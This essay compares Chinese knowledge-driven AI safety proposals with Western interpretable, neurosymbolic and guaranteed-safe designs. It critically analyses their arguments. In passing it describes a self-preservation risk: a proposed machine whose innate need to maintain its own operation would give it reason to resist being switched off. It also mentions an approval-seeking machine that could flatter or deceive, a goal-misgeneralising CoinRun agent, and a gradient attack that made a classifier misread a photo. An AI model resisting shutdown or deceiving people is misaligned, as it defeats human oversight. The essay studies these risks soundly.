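# Is knowledge-driven AI safer? Chinese claims compared with Western neurosymbolic, interpretable and guaranteed-safe arguments

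## What is being compared, and what "safer" can mean

Knowledge-driven AI is AI that reasons over explicitly represented facts, rules, causal relations or values. Writers usually contrast it with end-to-end learned systems, such as large language models, which learn how to turn inputs into outputs from training data instead of using parts that a designer specified and a person can read. Learned systems dominate the field today, but several Chinese scientists hold that general AI built on explicit knowledge would be easier to understand and control. Researchers in Europe and North America make related claims for designs that people can read or check. How good these claims are depends a lot on the design and on what "safer" means, because the word covers several properties and a system can have some without the others.

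### A loan decision, made two ways

Symbolic AI, the older tradition, represents a problem in symbols that people can read and applies logic, rules and search to them. A neural network computes with numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person reading them.

The American credit-scoring company FICO once ran a contest on about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. Each record carries a label for whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind on payments within two years. A team at IBM Research entered a model that consists of two rules, and *TED* (2018), a paper on training models to give reasons with their answers, prints both with their thresholds. The model predicts that an applicant will repay if either rule holds:

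- The applicant has at least 23 credit accounts in good standing, an outside credit score of at least 70, and uses no more than 63% of the available revolving credit.
- The applicant has at most 22 such accounts, a score of at least 76, and uses no more than 78% of that credit.

For everyone else it predicts trouble. An applicant passes with 30 good accounts, a score of 74 and 40% of the credit in use. The same applicant fails with a score of 68, and a clerk can say exactly which condition caused the failure. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 72% for the two rules, against about 74% for the best model of any kind on the same data.

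The rules also produce a result that no banker would want. Someone with 22 good accounts, a score of 80 and 70% of their credit in use passes under the second rule. If that person opens one more account and keeps it in good order, the first rule applies instead, and its stricter 63% limit leads to a refusal. Anyone who works through the thresholds can find and fix this in a few minutes, but someone has to do that check.

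*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations of AI decisions, trained a three-layer neural network on the same records, using six of the 23 available features, and reached 73%. The comparison with the two rules is loose because the inputs differ. Each unit in such a network multiplies the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by weights w₁, w₂ and so on and adds up the products, rather than checking conditions about accounts or scores. In the simplest version, the perceptron of 1958, the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is greater than a threshold b, and 0 otherwise. Modern networks replace this step with smoother functions and stack the units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels as often as possible. The only complete explanation of why the network refused an applicant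 is the whole calculation.

People chose the columns this network works on, so even it is not fully end-to-end. A fully end-to-end system learns its own features from raw pixels, sound or text.

In this example, an algorithm at IBM extracted the two rules from the data and was required to keep the result short; no banker wrote them. So a model can be readable without containing any knowledge that people put there. The Chinese case is mainly about explicit knowledge, while part of the Western case is about readability, whatever its origin, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

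### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one whose designers have constrained its computation so that a person can follow it. The two loan rules are an extreme case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a spectrum from models whose variables a person can grasp all together to models with one light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. The IBM rules would fail such a constraint on the number of good accounts. She holds that no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but suggests sparsity as a useful measure for structured data, since people can handle only about seven items at once. By that standard, a list of 5,000 rules is barely more interpretable than a network, even if each rule makes sense alone.

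A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide responsibility for a prediction among the input features. Either might report that the application was rejected because of a high card balance. That may be a fair summary, but the network did not use that statement to reach its answer. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on readable rules for credit decisions, says that the explanation remains separate from the predictive model. It also cites a finding that LIME and SHAP explanations in credit scoring become less stable as the classes grow more unequal in size, for instance when defaulters are rare.

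Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), another entry that FICO honoured, describes a middle ground. Its two-layer additive model resembles a small neural network but breaks down into separate subscales. The short explanations it gives users are simpler than the full model and still consistent with it.

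### Why the first symbolic systems lost ground

Readable, knowledge-based AI is not a new idea. It led the field until the 1980s, and then it lost. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, are good witnesses to the reasons, because the lead author, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, wants explicit knowledge back and lists its past failures anyway. (The Zhu of this paper is Zhu Jun, also of Tsinghua, and not Zhu Songchun, who appears below.)

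The founders of symbolic AI first looked for reasoning methods that would work on any problem. These methods could stack blocks and play noughts and crosses, but they could not handle real tasks, and the programme stalled in the early 1970s. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford thought instead that intelligence rests on knowledge of particular fields. Between 1965 and 1975 he and his colleagues developed DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules. Later programs included MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and suggested antibiotics, and XCON, which configured computer hardware. These programs, known as expert systems, have two parts: a knowledge base, which engineers filled with if-then rules by interviewing specialists, and an inference engine, which chains the rules together to reach a conclusion.

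The first problem was the labour of filling the knowledge base. Zhang and colleagues note that people still did most of the work of turning text, images and speech into usable knowledge, and did it slowly. The second problem was brittleness. A system worked on the cases its designers had foreseen but could fail abruptly on others. Zhang and colleagues judge that existing symbolic methods handle only problems with complete information in a structured setting. Their example of success is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess meets both conditions, because the whole board is visible and every legal move is fixed in advance.

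Common sense was even harder to write down. The loan rules will process a four-year-old applicant because nobody specified that small children do not take out mortgages. People know an enormous number of such facts and rarely state them. Zhang and colleagues compare building a practical common-sense database to the Manhattan Project.

Neural networks avoided much of this because nobody had to write the knowledge down. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 Microsoft network that worked from raw pixels, with no help from experts, and misclassified 3.57% of images on a standard test, compared with 5.1% for people. Anyone who argues for explicit knowledge today therefore has to explain who will supply it, and what the system does when it meets something that nobody supplied. Machines could extract the knowledge, as IBM's algorithm did from the loan records. But extracted rules can contain flaws like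 the one about the 23rd account, and checking them at the scale of a general AI system might take as much work as writing rules by hand did.

### The two lines of argument

The usual proposal today is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, logic or programs. Almost nobody proposes going back to pure expert systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaProof as an example. In this mathematics system from Google DeepMind, a neural network proposes steps in a proof, and the formal proof language Lean checks them. People can inspect the finished proof, but they can't see why the network tried one lemma and not another. The paper also analyses language models that call a calculator, a database or a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. Under a definition that wide, neurosymbolic systems are harder to distinguish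 from large models, so anyone who claims they are safer needs to specify which ones.

Some of the proposals also rely on a world model, a representation of how the environment behaves and how actions change it. The two loan rules only sort applicants, so they are not a world model. A world model for lending would have to predict what happens to a household after the bank approves or refuses a loan, such as how spending responds to new credit or how a rise in interest rates affects repayments. It might consist of readable causal equations, or it might be a large opaque network.

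The Chinese argument has two main proponents. Zhang Bo calls for a "third generation" of AI that combines the first generation's knowledge-driven methods with the second's data-driven methods. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), wants agents to have explicit value functions as well as explicit knowledge.

The Western arguments are related, but their proponents want different things. Artur d'Avila Garcez of City St George's in London, Luis Lamb of Stony Brook University and Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who co-wrote the RAIL paper with others, argue for neurosymbolic hybrids. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. Another group, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, proposes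 "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a verifier checks a system against a world model and a formal specification of acceptable effects. Rudin would replace the opaque model, while a guaranteed-safe design could keep it if the verifier can check what it does.

### Four senses of "safer"

Researchers differ on what AI safety covers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts an influential 2016 list of problems, which centres on alignment and robustness, with wider schemes. One of these, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021), adds monitoring and the safety of the surrounding system. Four properties matter most for judging designs. The loan rules illustrate each one and show how a fully readable system can still lack it.

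| Sense of safety | What it means for a lending model | How two readable rules could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unusual inputs | Decisions stay sound for applicants and conditions unlike those in the records | The thresholds fit past borrowers and go wrong in a recession |
| Predictability and correctability by people | Staff can foresee the model's answers and change them | Staff can read the rules but have no authority to alter them |
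| Goals that match what people want | The model aims at what the people affected care about | It predicts late payment, and ignores whether the loan ruins the borrower |
| Resistance to misuse | People with bad intentions cannot turn it to harm | A lender adds a condition that shuts out one neighbourhood |

The left-hand column leaves out readability because readability is a feature of a design. The open question is which of the four properties it helps with, and how much. It is most closely linked to predictability. FICO's contest tested something like this by showing data scientists a model's explanations without its predictions and asking them to guess its output. The organisers based 70% of each entry's score on the accuracy of the guesses and 30% on their speed. IBM's two rules scored highest. That result is about whether people can anticipate the model, and doesn't show whether its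 lending decisions were good.

Other published schemes make similar distinctions. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) names robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as separate aims, and treats misuse as a further source of risk outside alignment. Zhu Songchun is a co-author, so these distinctions are familiar within the Chinese line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts harms by cause. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly goes against that intent, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing it. The paper adds structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The four senses leave out structural risks because no choice of architecture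 would settle them. DeepMind's definition of misuse also does not cover a developer, company or government that itself has a bad purpose.

An argument for one kind of safety doesn't establish another if a system can have the first without the second. Such systems are easy to find. For example, a fraudster could write a short list of rules that picks out elderly people with large savings and no close relatives. Every line would be legible, and the fraudster could predict and correct every choice the system made, but it would still serve a harmful goal.

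Robustness does not ensure good goals either. Ji and colleagues describe experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored it. The agent was still competent in the new conditions, but it did not pursue the intended goal. An agent with good aims can also cause harm because it lacks knowledge. Shah and colleagues imagine one that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

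The gap between good goals and resistance to misuse is the most awkward, because the two can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI which faithfully pursues the goals of the people in charge of it will also pursue their malicious goals, whereas nobody could reliably use a badly misaligned one for their own plans. They say that some alignment methods need not, in principle, raise the risk of misuse, but judge that many current ones plausibly do. Correctability carries a similar risk, because if an operator can rewrite a system's values by editing a readable file, so can anyone who takes the operator's place.

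Readability may still matter a good deal, since people can hardly fix a bad goal they cannot see. But it helps only if someone looks, understands what they read, has the power to change it, and wants the right thing. Anyone who argues that a system is safer because it is readable has to show that these conditions hold and state which of the four senses of "safer" they mean.

### What counts as evidence

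Five kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Published arguments establish what each author claims and for which design. Logical analysis can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, although the conclusion may still be true. Controlled experiments can measure whether people predict a readable model's behaviour, or correct its errors, better than an opaque one's, but they usually use tasks about as small as the loan example. Working systems show whether knowledge-driven designs can do useful work at scale and how large learned models behave when people depend on them, but comparisons between the two rarely hold everything else equal. Official documents, such as laws, plans and funding programmes, show what governments want from controllable AI but are poor evidence that any design delivers it.

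## The Chinese case in its authors' own publications

Zhang Bo's case for explicit knowledge began with worries about reliability. In May 2019, at the opening of a research centre at Tsinghua University, he announced more basic research on third-generation AI. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reports his concerns that people struggle to explain the decisions of learned systems and that these systems' performance can collapse in bad conditions. He concluded that the next generation needs to be comprehensible and more robust if people are going to use it where safety or security is at stake. Zhu Jun, the centre's director, told the agency that progress on the underlying theory is hard to predict. A year later, Zhang, Zhu and their colleague Su Hang set out the programme in full.

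### Why a photograph of the Alps became a "dog"

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on Inception v3, an image classifier that had correctly labelled a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. They altered the photograph using the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, which computes the network's gradients, numbers that show how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The method changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, then recomputes the gradients and repeats, carrying over part of the direction of earlier steps. After ten rounds, the photograph would still look like the same mountains to a person, but the network labelled it "dog" with 99.99% confidence.

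The network's confidence is as worrying as its mistake, because a common precaution is to let a system act alone when its confidence is high and pass doubtful cases to a person. It would have let this error through, since the network's confidence in "dog" was higher than its earlier confidence in "Alps".

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the theory of machine learning. Training searches a family of candidate functions f_θ for the one with the lowest average error on the data D:

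f* = arg min E_D [ l(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and l is the penalty for getting the label wrong. As the amount of data grows, f* approaches the true relation between inputs and labels if three assumptions hold: the choice of network and penalty does not depend on the data, the sample is practically unlimited, and the training examples are complete and free of noise. Real observations are always incomplete and noisy, so this convergence is not guaranteed, and poor data make the network perform worse on new cases.

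They also blame the kind of pattern that networks learn. Their example is unit 147 in a late layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. The unit responds most strongly to a small patch on a bird's head, and the network relies heavily on that patch to recognise birds. Adversarial pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contain a similar patch activate the same unit, and the network labels them as birds too.

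The Chinese word for "safe" in this paper, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Most of the paper's concrete evidence about safety involves attacks of this kind, so it is relevant to robustness to unusual inputs, but we can learn little from it about whether a system has good goals.

### Two spaces: from pixels to symbols

If networks fail because they learn fragments, one remedy is to make them learn parts that mean something to people. A system could look for a dog's legs, head and tail and recognise the animal from how these fit together. Zhang and colleagues build this idea into what they call the dual-space model, which has two connected layers:

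- A continuous space of feature vectors stands in for perception. A vector here is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image or a sound.
- A discrete space of symbols stands in for reasoning. It holds explicit knowledge, much of which the system should acquire automatically from text.

The system has to "raise" vectors into symbols, guided by the knowledge in the symbol space. With the Alps photograph, the network would first compute features from the pixels. Knowledge about dogs would then direct a search for legs, a head and a tail, and without those parts the symbol "dog" should not appear. An attacker would have to fake several parts in a plausible arrangement, which ought to be harder than shifting one overall score. But the part detectors would probably be neural networks themselves, so the attacker could attack those. The paper reports no attack on a complete dual-space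 system, and the expected gain in robustness is still a hypothesis.

The design also has to solve symbol grounding, the problem of linking a symbol inside a machine to the thing it stands for. In the old expert systems, a symbol such as "dog" had only the meaning that programmers assigned to it, which Zhang and colleagues call "parasitic" meaning. People acquire "intrinsic" meaning, mostly through their senses and actions, and the researchers want machines to acquire something like it.

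Someone still has to supply the knowledge, and their example of how to do it is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers wrote only part of Watson's knowledge base by hand. The program used a baseline collection of text to find related documents on the web, then extracted short passages, scored them and merged them into a larger collection. The source texts amounted to about 200 million printed pages. Watson used up to a hundred reasoning methods to answer a question. It broke the question into pieces, searched for candidate answers and filtered them down to about 100. It then gathered evidence for each candidate, scored that evidence taking the source's reliability into account, and ranked the answers by confidence.

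Watson shows that explicit knowledge doesn't have to come from years of interviews with specialists. At that scale, though, a person can check the evidence behind one answer but can't read all 200 million pages or easily foresee how a hundred scoring methods will combine.

The Tsinghua researchers report partial results of their own on perception. They trained a six-layer network on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds with simple backgrounds, with a penalty that forced each layer to represent a picture using few active units. Some output units then responded to the outline of a whole face, car, elephant or bird. They acknowledge that this captures only part of an object's meaning, because the network cannot yet separate wholes, parts and sub-parts as symbols require.

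Another of their projects, Triple-GAN, trains three networks together. A generator makes pictures from given labels, a classifier assigns labels to real pictures, and a discriminator classifies picture-label pairs by whether they come from the real labelled data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the generator learns what objects look like, that this amounts to intrinsic meaning, and that the classifier improves as a result. They may well be right about performance, but the method helps readability less, because the generator stores its knowledge in weights that are no easier to read than the classifier's.

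Some concepts need experience as well as pictures. The authors give eating and sleeping as examples, and propose reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adopts the policy with the highest expected total reward. They warn that its performance often falls sharply when information is incomplete or data are scarce. They do not address the safety problem of choosing the reward, which defines what the agent pursues. The CoinRun agent that ran past the relocated coin also learned from rewards, so adding reinforcement learning to a dual-space system raises the question of what goals it will pursue.

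### One space, with a penalty for unreadable features

The single-space model instead does everything in vectors, because computers process them fast and many mathematical methods apply to them. The system must first convert words into vectors. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, adjusts each word's vector to predict the words that tend to occur nearby, so words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "quasi-semantic" space, which keeps some of the words' meaning but loses much of it. The system must also raise features from images and speech into this space before it can combine them with text.

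In 2020 this worked badly for hard questions. The team built a system that answered multiple-choice questions about a textbook passage and its picture, such as how many types of layer lie beneath the continental crust, and reported that it did only slightly better than guessing on such questions. The report shows the team's candour, but it predates large models that handle both text and images, so it isn't a useful guide to current systems.

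The single-space model keeps the network, so it has to make the network's inner workings easier to understand. The researchers had already built a visualisation tool called CNNVis to explain finished networks, as well as a method that adds adjustable gates to a network and searches for the smallest sub-network whose output stays close to the original's. But they concede that such methods force an explanation onto a finished model, and that nobody has settled whether the explanation matches how the network works inside. Rudin makes a similar complaint about post hoc explanation.

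Their alternative changes the training itself. The paper's equation 10 reads:

L(x, y, s) = −log p(y | x, h) + λ L_I(φ(x), s)

The network is trained to minimize L. In the first term, p is the probability that the network, with hidden state h, gives to the desired output y for an input x. This term shrinks as the network gets better at its task. In the second term, φ(x) stands for the features that the network computes from the input, and s for human-understandable topics that the researchers extract from accompanying text. L_I grows as the features move away from those topics, and λ sets how much that mismatch counts.

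Suppose, with invented figures, that one version of the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 but has features that match the topics poorly, with L_I at 0.5. Another version gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 but has an L_I of only 0.1. Using natural logarithms, their task losses are about 0.105 and 0.223. If λ is 0.1, the total losses are 0.155 and 0.233, so training favours the more accurate version. If λ is 1, the totals are 0.605 and 0.323, so training favours the more readable one. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.3. In real cases accuracy need not fall, since the text may contain information that the picture lacks, which the authors hope to exploit.

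This is the most precise version of the interpretability claim in the paper. It also avoids much of the old manual work, because the topics come from text instead of being written by engineers. But the formula doesn't cover robustness, the system's goals or misuse. A low L_I means that the features agree with the chosen topics on the training data. It doesn't prove that they will still agree after someone alters the pixels, and Zhang and colleagues give no measurements of this for the method.

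They treat robustness separately. One of their defences cleans an altered picture until it produces nearly the same activity in the network's upper layers as the original would. It won the defence track of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Another trains several networks together to agree on the correct label but disagree about the wrong ones, so that a single attack is less likely to fool them all. Even so, they write that most defences rest on trial and error and that new attacks have quickly defeated many of them. They think this is partly because deep learning only fits functions and lacks anything like human understanding, and they take it as a reason to bring in knowledge.

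Their most developed way of doing that inside a single space is Bayesian learning. A Bayesian system keeps many hypotheses and weighs each by the rule p(h_i | d) = α p(d | h_i) p(h_i). Here h_i is a hypothesis (not the hidden state above), d is the data, and α makes the probabilities add up to one. Knowledge enters through p(h_i), which represents what the designers believed beforehand. When plausible hypotheses disagree about an unfamiliar input, the prediction spreads over several answers, so a user can see that the system is uncertain. The Inception network lacked this safety property when it labelled the Alps a dog. For large networks, however, the full sum over hypotheses takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it, and the reported uncertainty is then approximate too.

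### Three spaces, and what Zhang and his colleagues concede

The final proposal combines the two designs into a triple-space model. A feature space holds sensory input, a symbol space holds explicit knowledge, and the quasi-semantic vector space lies between them. The system works upward by raising features into meaningful vectors and abstracting those into symbols. It also works downward, embedding symbols as vectors and projecting them onto features, so that its knowledge can shape its perception.

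Zhang and colleagues write that a machine that worked like the brain would be explainable and robust, and that once perception produces a machine's basic symbols, the problem of explaining its behaviour is fundamentally solved. But they admit that, because people know so little about how the brain works, they cannot say whether the meanings a machine builds up through interaction will be the same as human ones. They are equally unsure how far better algorithms can repair deep learning, so they recommend following both routes at once, as the triple-space model does.

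The uncertainty about meanings affects the safety claim more than the authors acknowledge. People can use a readable symbol to predict a machine only if the symbol means roughly the same thing to the machine as it does to them. Grounding gives a symbol some connection to the world but doesn't guarantee this match. For example, a care robot might have the explicit rule "do not leave the patient in distress", but a learned concept of distress that covers crying and shouting and not silent pain. A nurse could read the rule and wrongly expect the robot to stay with a patient in silent pain. She might even be worse off than with an opaque robot, because she would have less reason to check.

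The English abstract of the 2020 paper calls it imperative to combine the two paradigms. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), says that safe, reliable and extensible AI requires a new theory that is explainable and robust, and proposes combining the paradigms to provide it. These statements describe what safe AI needs, but don't claim that a system with those features will be safe.

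On misuse, his group's 2020 paper deals with outsiders who manipulate a system's inputs, not with owners who have a bad purpose. This is also narrower than the aim reported by Xinhua, which said Tsinghua hoped to prevent "abuse and malicious behavior" of AI models.

### Zhu Songchun: agents with values of their own

Zhu Songchun starts with what an agent wants, which the Tsinghua paper leaves aside. "AI gets a mind of its own", a March 2025 feature in the journal *Science*, sets out his view. BIGAI reprints it in Chinese and English under the title *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* magazine reports Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough"). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The article was supported by BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both of which Zhu heads, so it is a good record of his claims but a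 weak independent check on them.

Zhu himself worked on the data-driven statistical methods he criticises. In 2005, at the Lotus Hill Institute, he created a large set of labelled images that the feature describes as the first of its kind. He came to think that big data sets and particular learning methods would never be enough. In his favourite comparison, large language models are parrots, which can imitate many words, while general AI should be a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the physical world.

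This is a claim about capability, and on its own it suggests that the crow is less safe, because a crow can cause harm directly while a parrot that repeats something harmful needs a listener to act on it. The comparison is also dated, since companies now run large models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The case that Zhu's crow would be safer than a learned agent depends on the claim that people can see its goals.

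He describes an agent by three components, which together form the CUV framework:

- C is the cognitive architecture, the machinery with which the agent reasons, learns and makes decisions.
- U is a set of potential functions, which represent how well the agent can understand its surroundings and act on them.
- V is a set of value functions, arranged in a hierarchy, which supply the agent's motivation.

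Each agent is then a point in a mathematical space with these three parts, and Zhu uses the space to describe how agents learn and reflect on themselves. In an example from the feature, an agent comes across a baby crying on the floor while it is cleaning. U covers whether the agent recognises the distress and knows how to comfort a child, V covers whether comforting the child matters more to it than finishing the cleaning, and C covers how it combines the two to choose an action. BIGAI uses scenes like this in its Tong Test, with a virtual child called Tongtong as the test subject.

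Zhang and colleagues use "value function" in its reinforcement learning sense, the total reward that an agent can expect from a given situation. In the CUV framework, value functions are the source of the agent's motives, and the agent is supposed to act because something matters to it, without waiting for instructions. Zhu connects this with the "teachings of the heart", the school of the sixteenth-century philosopher Wang Yangming, which he calls crucial for guiding AGI towards behaviour that benefits people.

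Separating U from V is useful for safety analysis, whatever one thinks of Zhu's systems. It lets an engineer ask whether an agent failed through ignorance or through bad priorities, which need different repairs. But an agent can have values that nobody can read. The framework can help people control an agent only if V is explicit, V contains the right values, and the agent's behaviour follows from V. The feature gives no equation for V and no measurement of how closely any agent's actions match its stated values.

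BIGAI's text says that AGI will behave like humans and, since not all humans are benevolent, may act against humanity's interests. As a safeguard, it suggests a mutual theory of mind, in which agents and people can each model what the other thinks and wants. The English text links this to the golden rule, to treat others as you want them to treat you. The Chinese text uses the Confucian version, not to do to others what you would not want for yourself. The difference could be large for a powerful machine. Under the Confucian rule, it would hold back, while under the English one it would act on its guess about what others would like. Both rules become unreliable if the machine's wants are unlike ours.

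Zhu also says in the feature that general AI should not need vast data sets. Supporters call this "small data, big tasks". They expect an agent with a good causal and social understanding to manage a wide range of tasks after a few examples, whereas current systems learn narrow tasks from vast amounts of data. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary subtitled "Giving Machines a 'Heart'", presents the CUV framework as China's second growth curve in AI. According to the AI-generated digest that accompanies it, the "small data, big tasks" approach makes explainable AI possible in fields such as medicine and law, where ethics matters.

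The commentary has no named author, so it can't count as a statement by Zhu, but it shows how his supporters were presenting the idea in May 2026. Its inference from small data to explainability is weak. A system that learns from ten examples can be as opaque as one that learns from ten billion, and the two rules for home loans in the earlier example came from thousands of records. An explicit causal model might both reduce the data needed and make the system readable, but the readability would then come from the model rather than from the small amount of data. Caixin's digest also describes an incubator that BIGAI co-founded in Shanghai to develop companies on this basis, so the institute has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the claim.

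### Zhu's answer to Stuart Russell

Zhu made his most direct statement about control at SafeAI 2023, on a panel with Stuart Russell, a proponent of guaranteed safe AI. Russell asked how people could keep AGI agents in check. In the version BIGAI reprints, Zhu replied that "we can gradually loosen the capability and value space of agents". He compared this with robots, which engineers first confine to a cage and then give more permissions, and pointed to self-driving cars that already operate on specified roads. He added that agents can have more freedom once people have proved them safe and controllable, and that understanding and transparency are the safeguard. If people can represent an agent's cognitive architecture explicitly and understand how it works, he said, they will be "better equipped to control" it.

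This answer contains two ideas that need different evidence. One is gradual release. In CUV terms, where every agent is a point in a space, a cage can be read as a region of that space that developers enlarge as they gain confidence. But gradual release doesn't depend on knowledge-driven design. A company can restrict a large language model to a few tools and customers and then extend its permissions, and self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks. Zhu's own example therefore supports caution in deployment but offers little support for readable architecture.

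Gradual release also has a gap that is easy to miss in the analogy. Evidence from inside the cage covers only the actions possible there. A household agent that can only speak may be harmless for a year, but that is little evidence of how it will behave once it can spend money. Widening the permitted values is even harder, because a new value can change how an agent uses abilities it already had.

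Explicit representation can in principle fill this gap. If engineers could read an agent's values and reasoning, they could work out in advance what it would do with a bank account, much as the clerk could work out what the loan rules would do with a new applicant. This is the best safety argument in Zhu's published remarks, and he puts it modestly. It applies only if people manage to represent the architecture and understand it, and he claims only "better equipped", which falls well short of "safe". The feature doesn't report Russell's response.

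Zhu's claim depends on the representation being explicit, but he does not specify how fine-grained it has to be. A diagram with boxes for C, U and V would explicitly represent an architecture and still be of little use if each box contained a large neural network. A team could plausibly check the whole representation if it covered only a few dozen values and some simple physics. The representation for an agent with the range of an adult human might be as unmanageable as Watson's library. Zhu's group has also run experiments with people and robots, which test the claim better than the panel discussion does.

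### Stronger claims from less established authors

Other Chinese writers make a much stronger safety claim than either Zhang or Zhu. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Capability Boundaries of Large AI Models*, Zeng, Chen and Chen (2023) claim that their framework would achieve "safety far exceeding that of current artificial intelligence" (machine translation). The paper, posted on the Chinese preprint server ChinaXiv, lists affiliations with Tsinghua University's library, a Beijing technology company and a high school attached to Tsinghua. Zhang Bo's institute is not listed, so the Tsinghua affiliations do not imply its endorsement.

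Developers currently shape large models with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers with high ratings. Zeng and colleagues compare the model to a child who has earned a doctorate but has no sense of right and wrong, and the feedback to parents who run behind shouting "yes" and "no". They think the problem is that the model's knowledge is in a form people can't read, so people can't write basic needs into it beforehand and have to patch the model's behaviour afterwards.

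They propose a knowledge network in a form people can understand, which they describe as essentially a database. Designers would place a small kernel of benefits and harms in it. The machine would learn from few examples, connect everything it learns to these preset needs, and predict how much benefit or harm each course of action would bring. The needs would include a wish for human approval, with morality and obedience to the law as higher values. The authors consider current AI dangerous because it pursues a single objective by any means, and believe that having several needs at once would restrain it.

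They only partly side with symbolic AI. They report that they spent several years trying to define concepts by symbols and gave up, because a word such as "dog" can mean an animal or a person, and can be praise or an insult. They decided that a concept is defined only by its relations to all other knowledge, and they note that large models already build networks of such relations.

The safety conclusion doesn't follow from any of this. If the machine adds up its predicted benefits and harms and picks the largest total, it again has a single objective, with more terms. The paper gives no rule for trading one need against another. A machine with a need for approval can meet it by behaving well, but also by flattering or deceiving people. Zeng and colleagues also say that the innate needs must include maintaining the machine's own operation, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries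 to switch it off. They expect such machines to program themselves and develop into superintelligence. The paper contains no experiments and refers to the authors' own patents for technical details, so it has no measurements to support "far exceeding".

Hu (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, makes a similar promise with more machinery. Hu Keyi is a student at Tongji University in Shanghai, which makes this a Chinese paper, though it is hardly part of a common school. Its references include Rudin and Russell, and neither Zhang Bo nor Zhu Songchun. Hu proposes to build cognition from "logical atoms", connected by explicit links that a person can inspect. The system gives each possible event a weight equal to its benefit multiplied by its probability, and traces every benefit back to a short list of initial weights, which stand for basic values:

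Weight = Σ (initial weight_i × relevance_i)

Hu claims "radical explainability" and traceable values, and tests a small program on two invented scenarios. In one, a hungry scholar in a burning building can carry out either scientific notes or canned food. The notes score 20.80 and the food 0.80, and the program prints the reasons, including the value of the notes to civilisation and the greater risk of death. In the other, the program is presented with alien life unlike anything on Earth (similarity score 0.106) and chooses to observe it from a distance.

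The trace is real and would help someone correct the program, but it can't show that the choice is right, because the result depends on numbers that a person put in. In a simplified version, let civilisation have an initial weight of 10 and the scholar's survival a weight of W. Suppose that saving the notes has a relevance of 0.9 to civilisation and −0.2 to survival, while saving the food has a relevance of 0.3 to survival. The notes then score 9 − 0.2W and the food 0.3W. The notes score higher at W = 8, by 7.4 to 2.4, but the food scores higher at W = 20, by 6 to 5. Every step is legible in both cases, but the formula can't determine which weight is better. Hu sensibly proposes that expert committees and the public should settle the weights, though this moves the hard part outside the architecture.

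Scaling up would also make the system less explainable. Hu would write the 100 to 500 most basic atoms by hand and use large language models to fill in most of the particular objects and properties. An opaque model would then supply much of the knowledge in a system promoted for its full transparency. Hu describes the work as still "at a conceptual stage", which is fair but hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have established a foundation for trustworthy AGI.

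### Safety claims and capability claims

Many of these authors' promises concern capability. Zhang and colleagues say that background knowledge lets a system learn from small samples and transfer what it learns to new fields. Zhu wants agents that set their own goals and manage with little data, and BIGAI advertises Tongtong as the world's first general agent. These abilities may be useful, but they don't make a system safer by default. Learning from few examples might help a robot avoid an accident it has seen once, but it would equally help a fraudster's program adapt to a new victim. The table covers only safety claims. In it, an absolute claim is one made without conditions.

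| Claim | Sense of safety | Form | Support that the authors offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua: Zhang says AI in safety-critical uses needs to be comprehensible and more robust | Robustness; predictability | Conditional on such use | Known weaknesses of learned systems |
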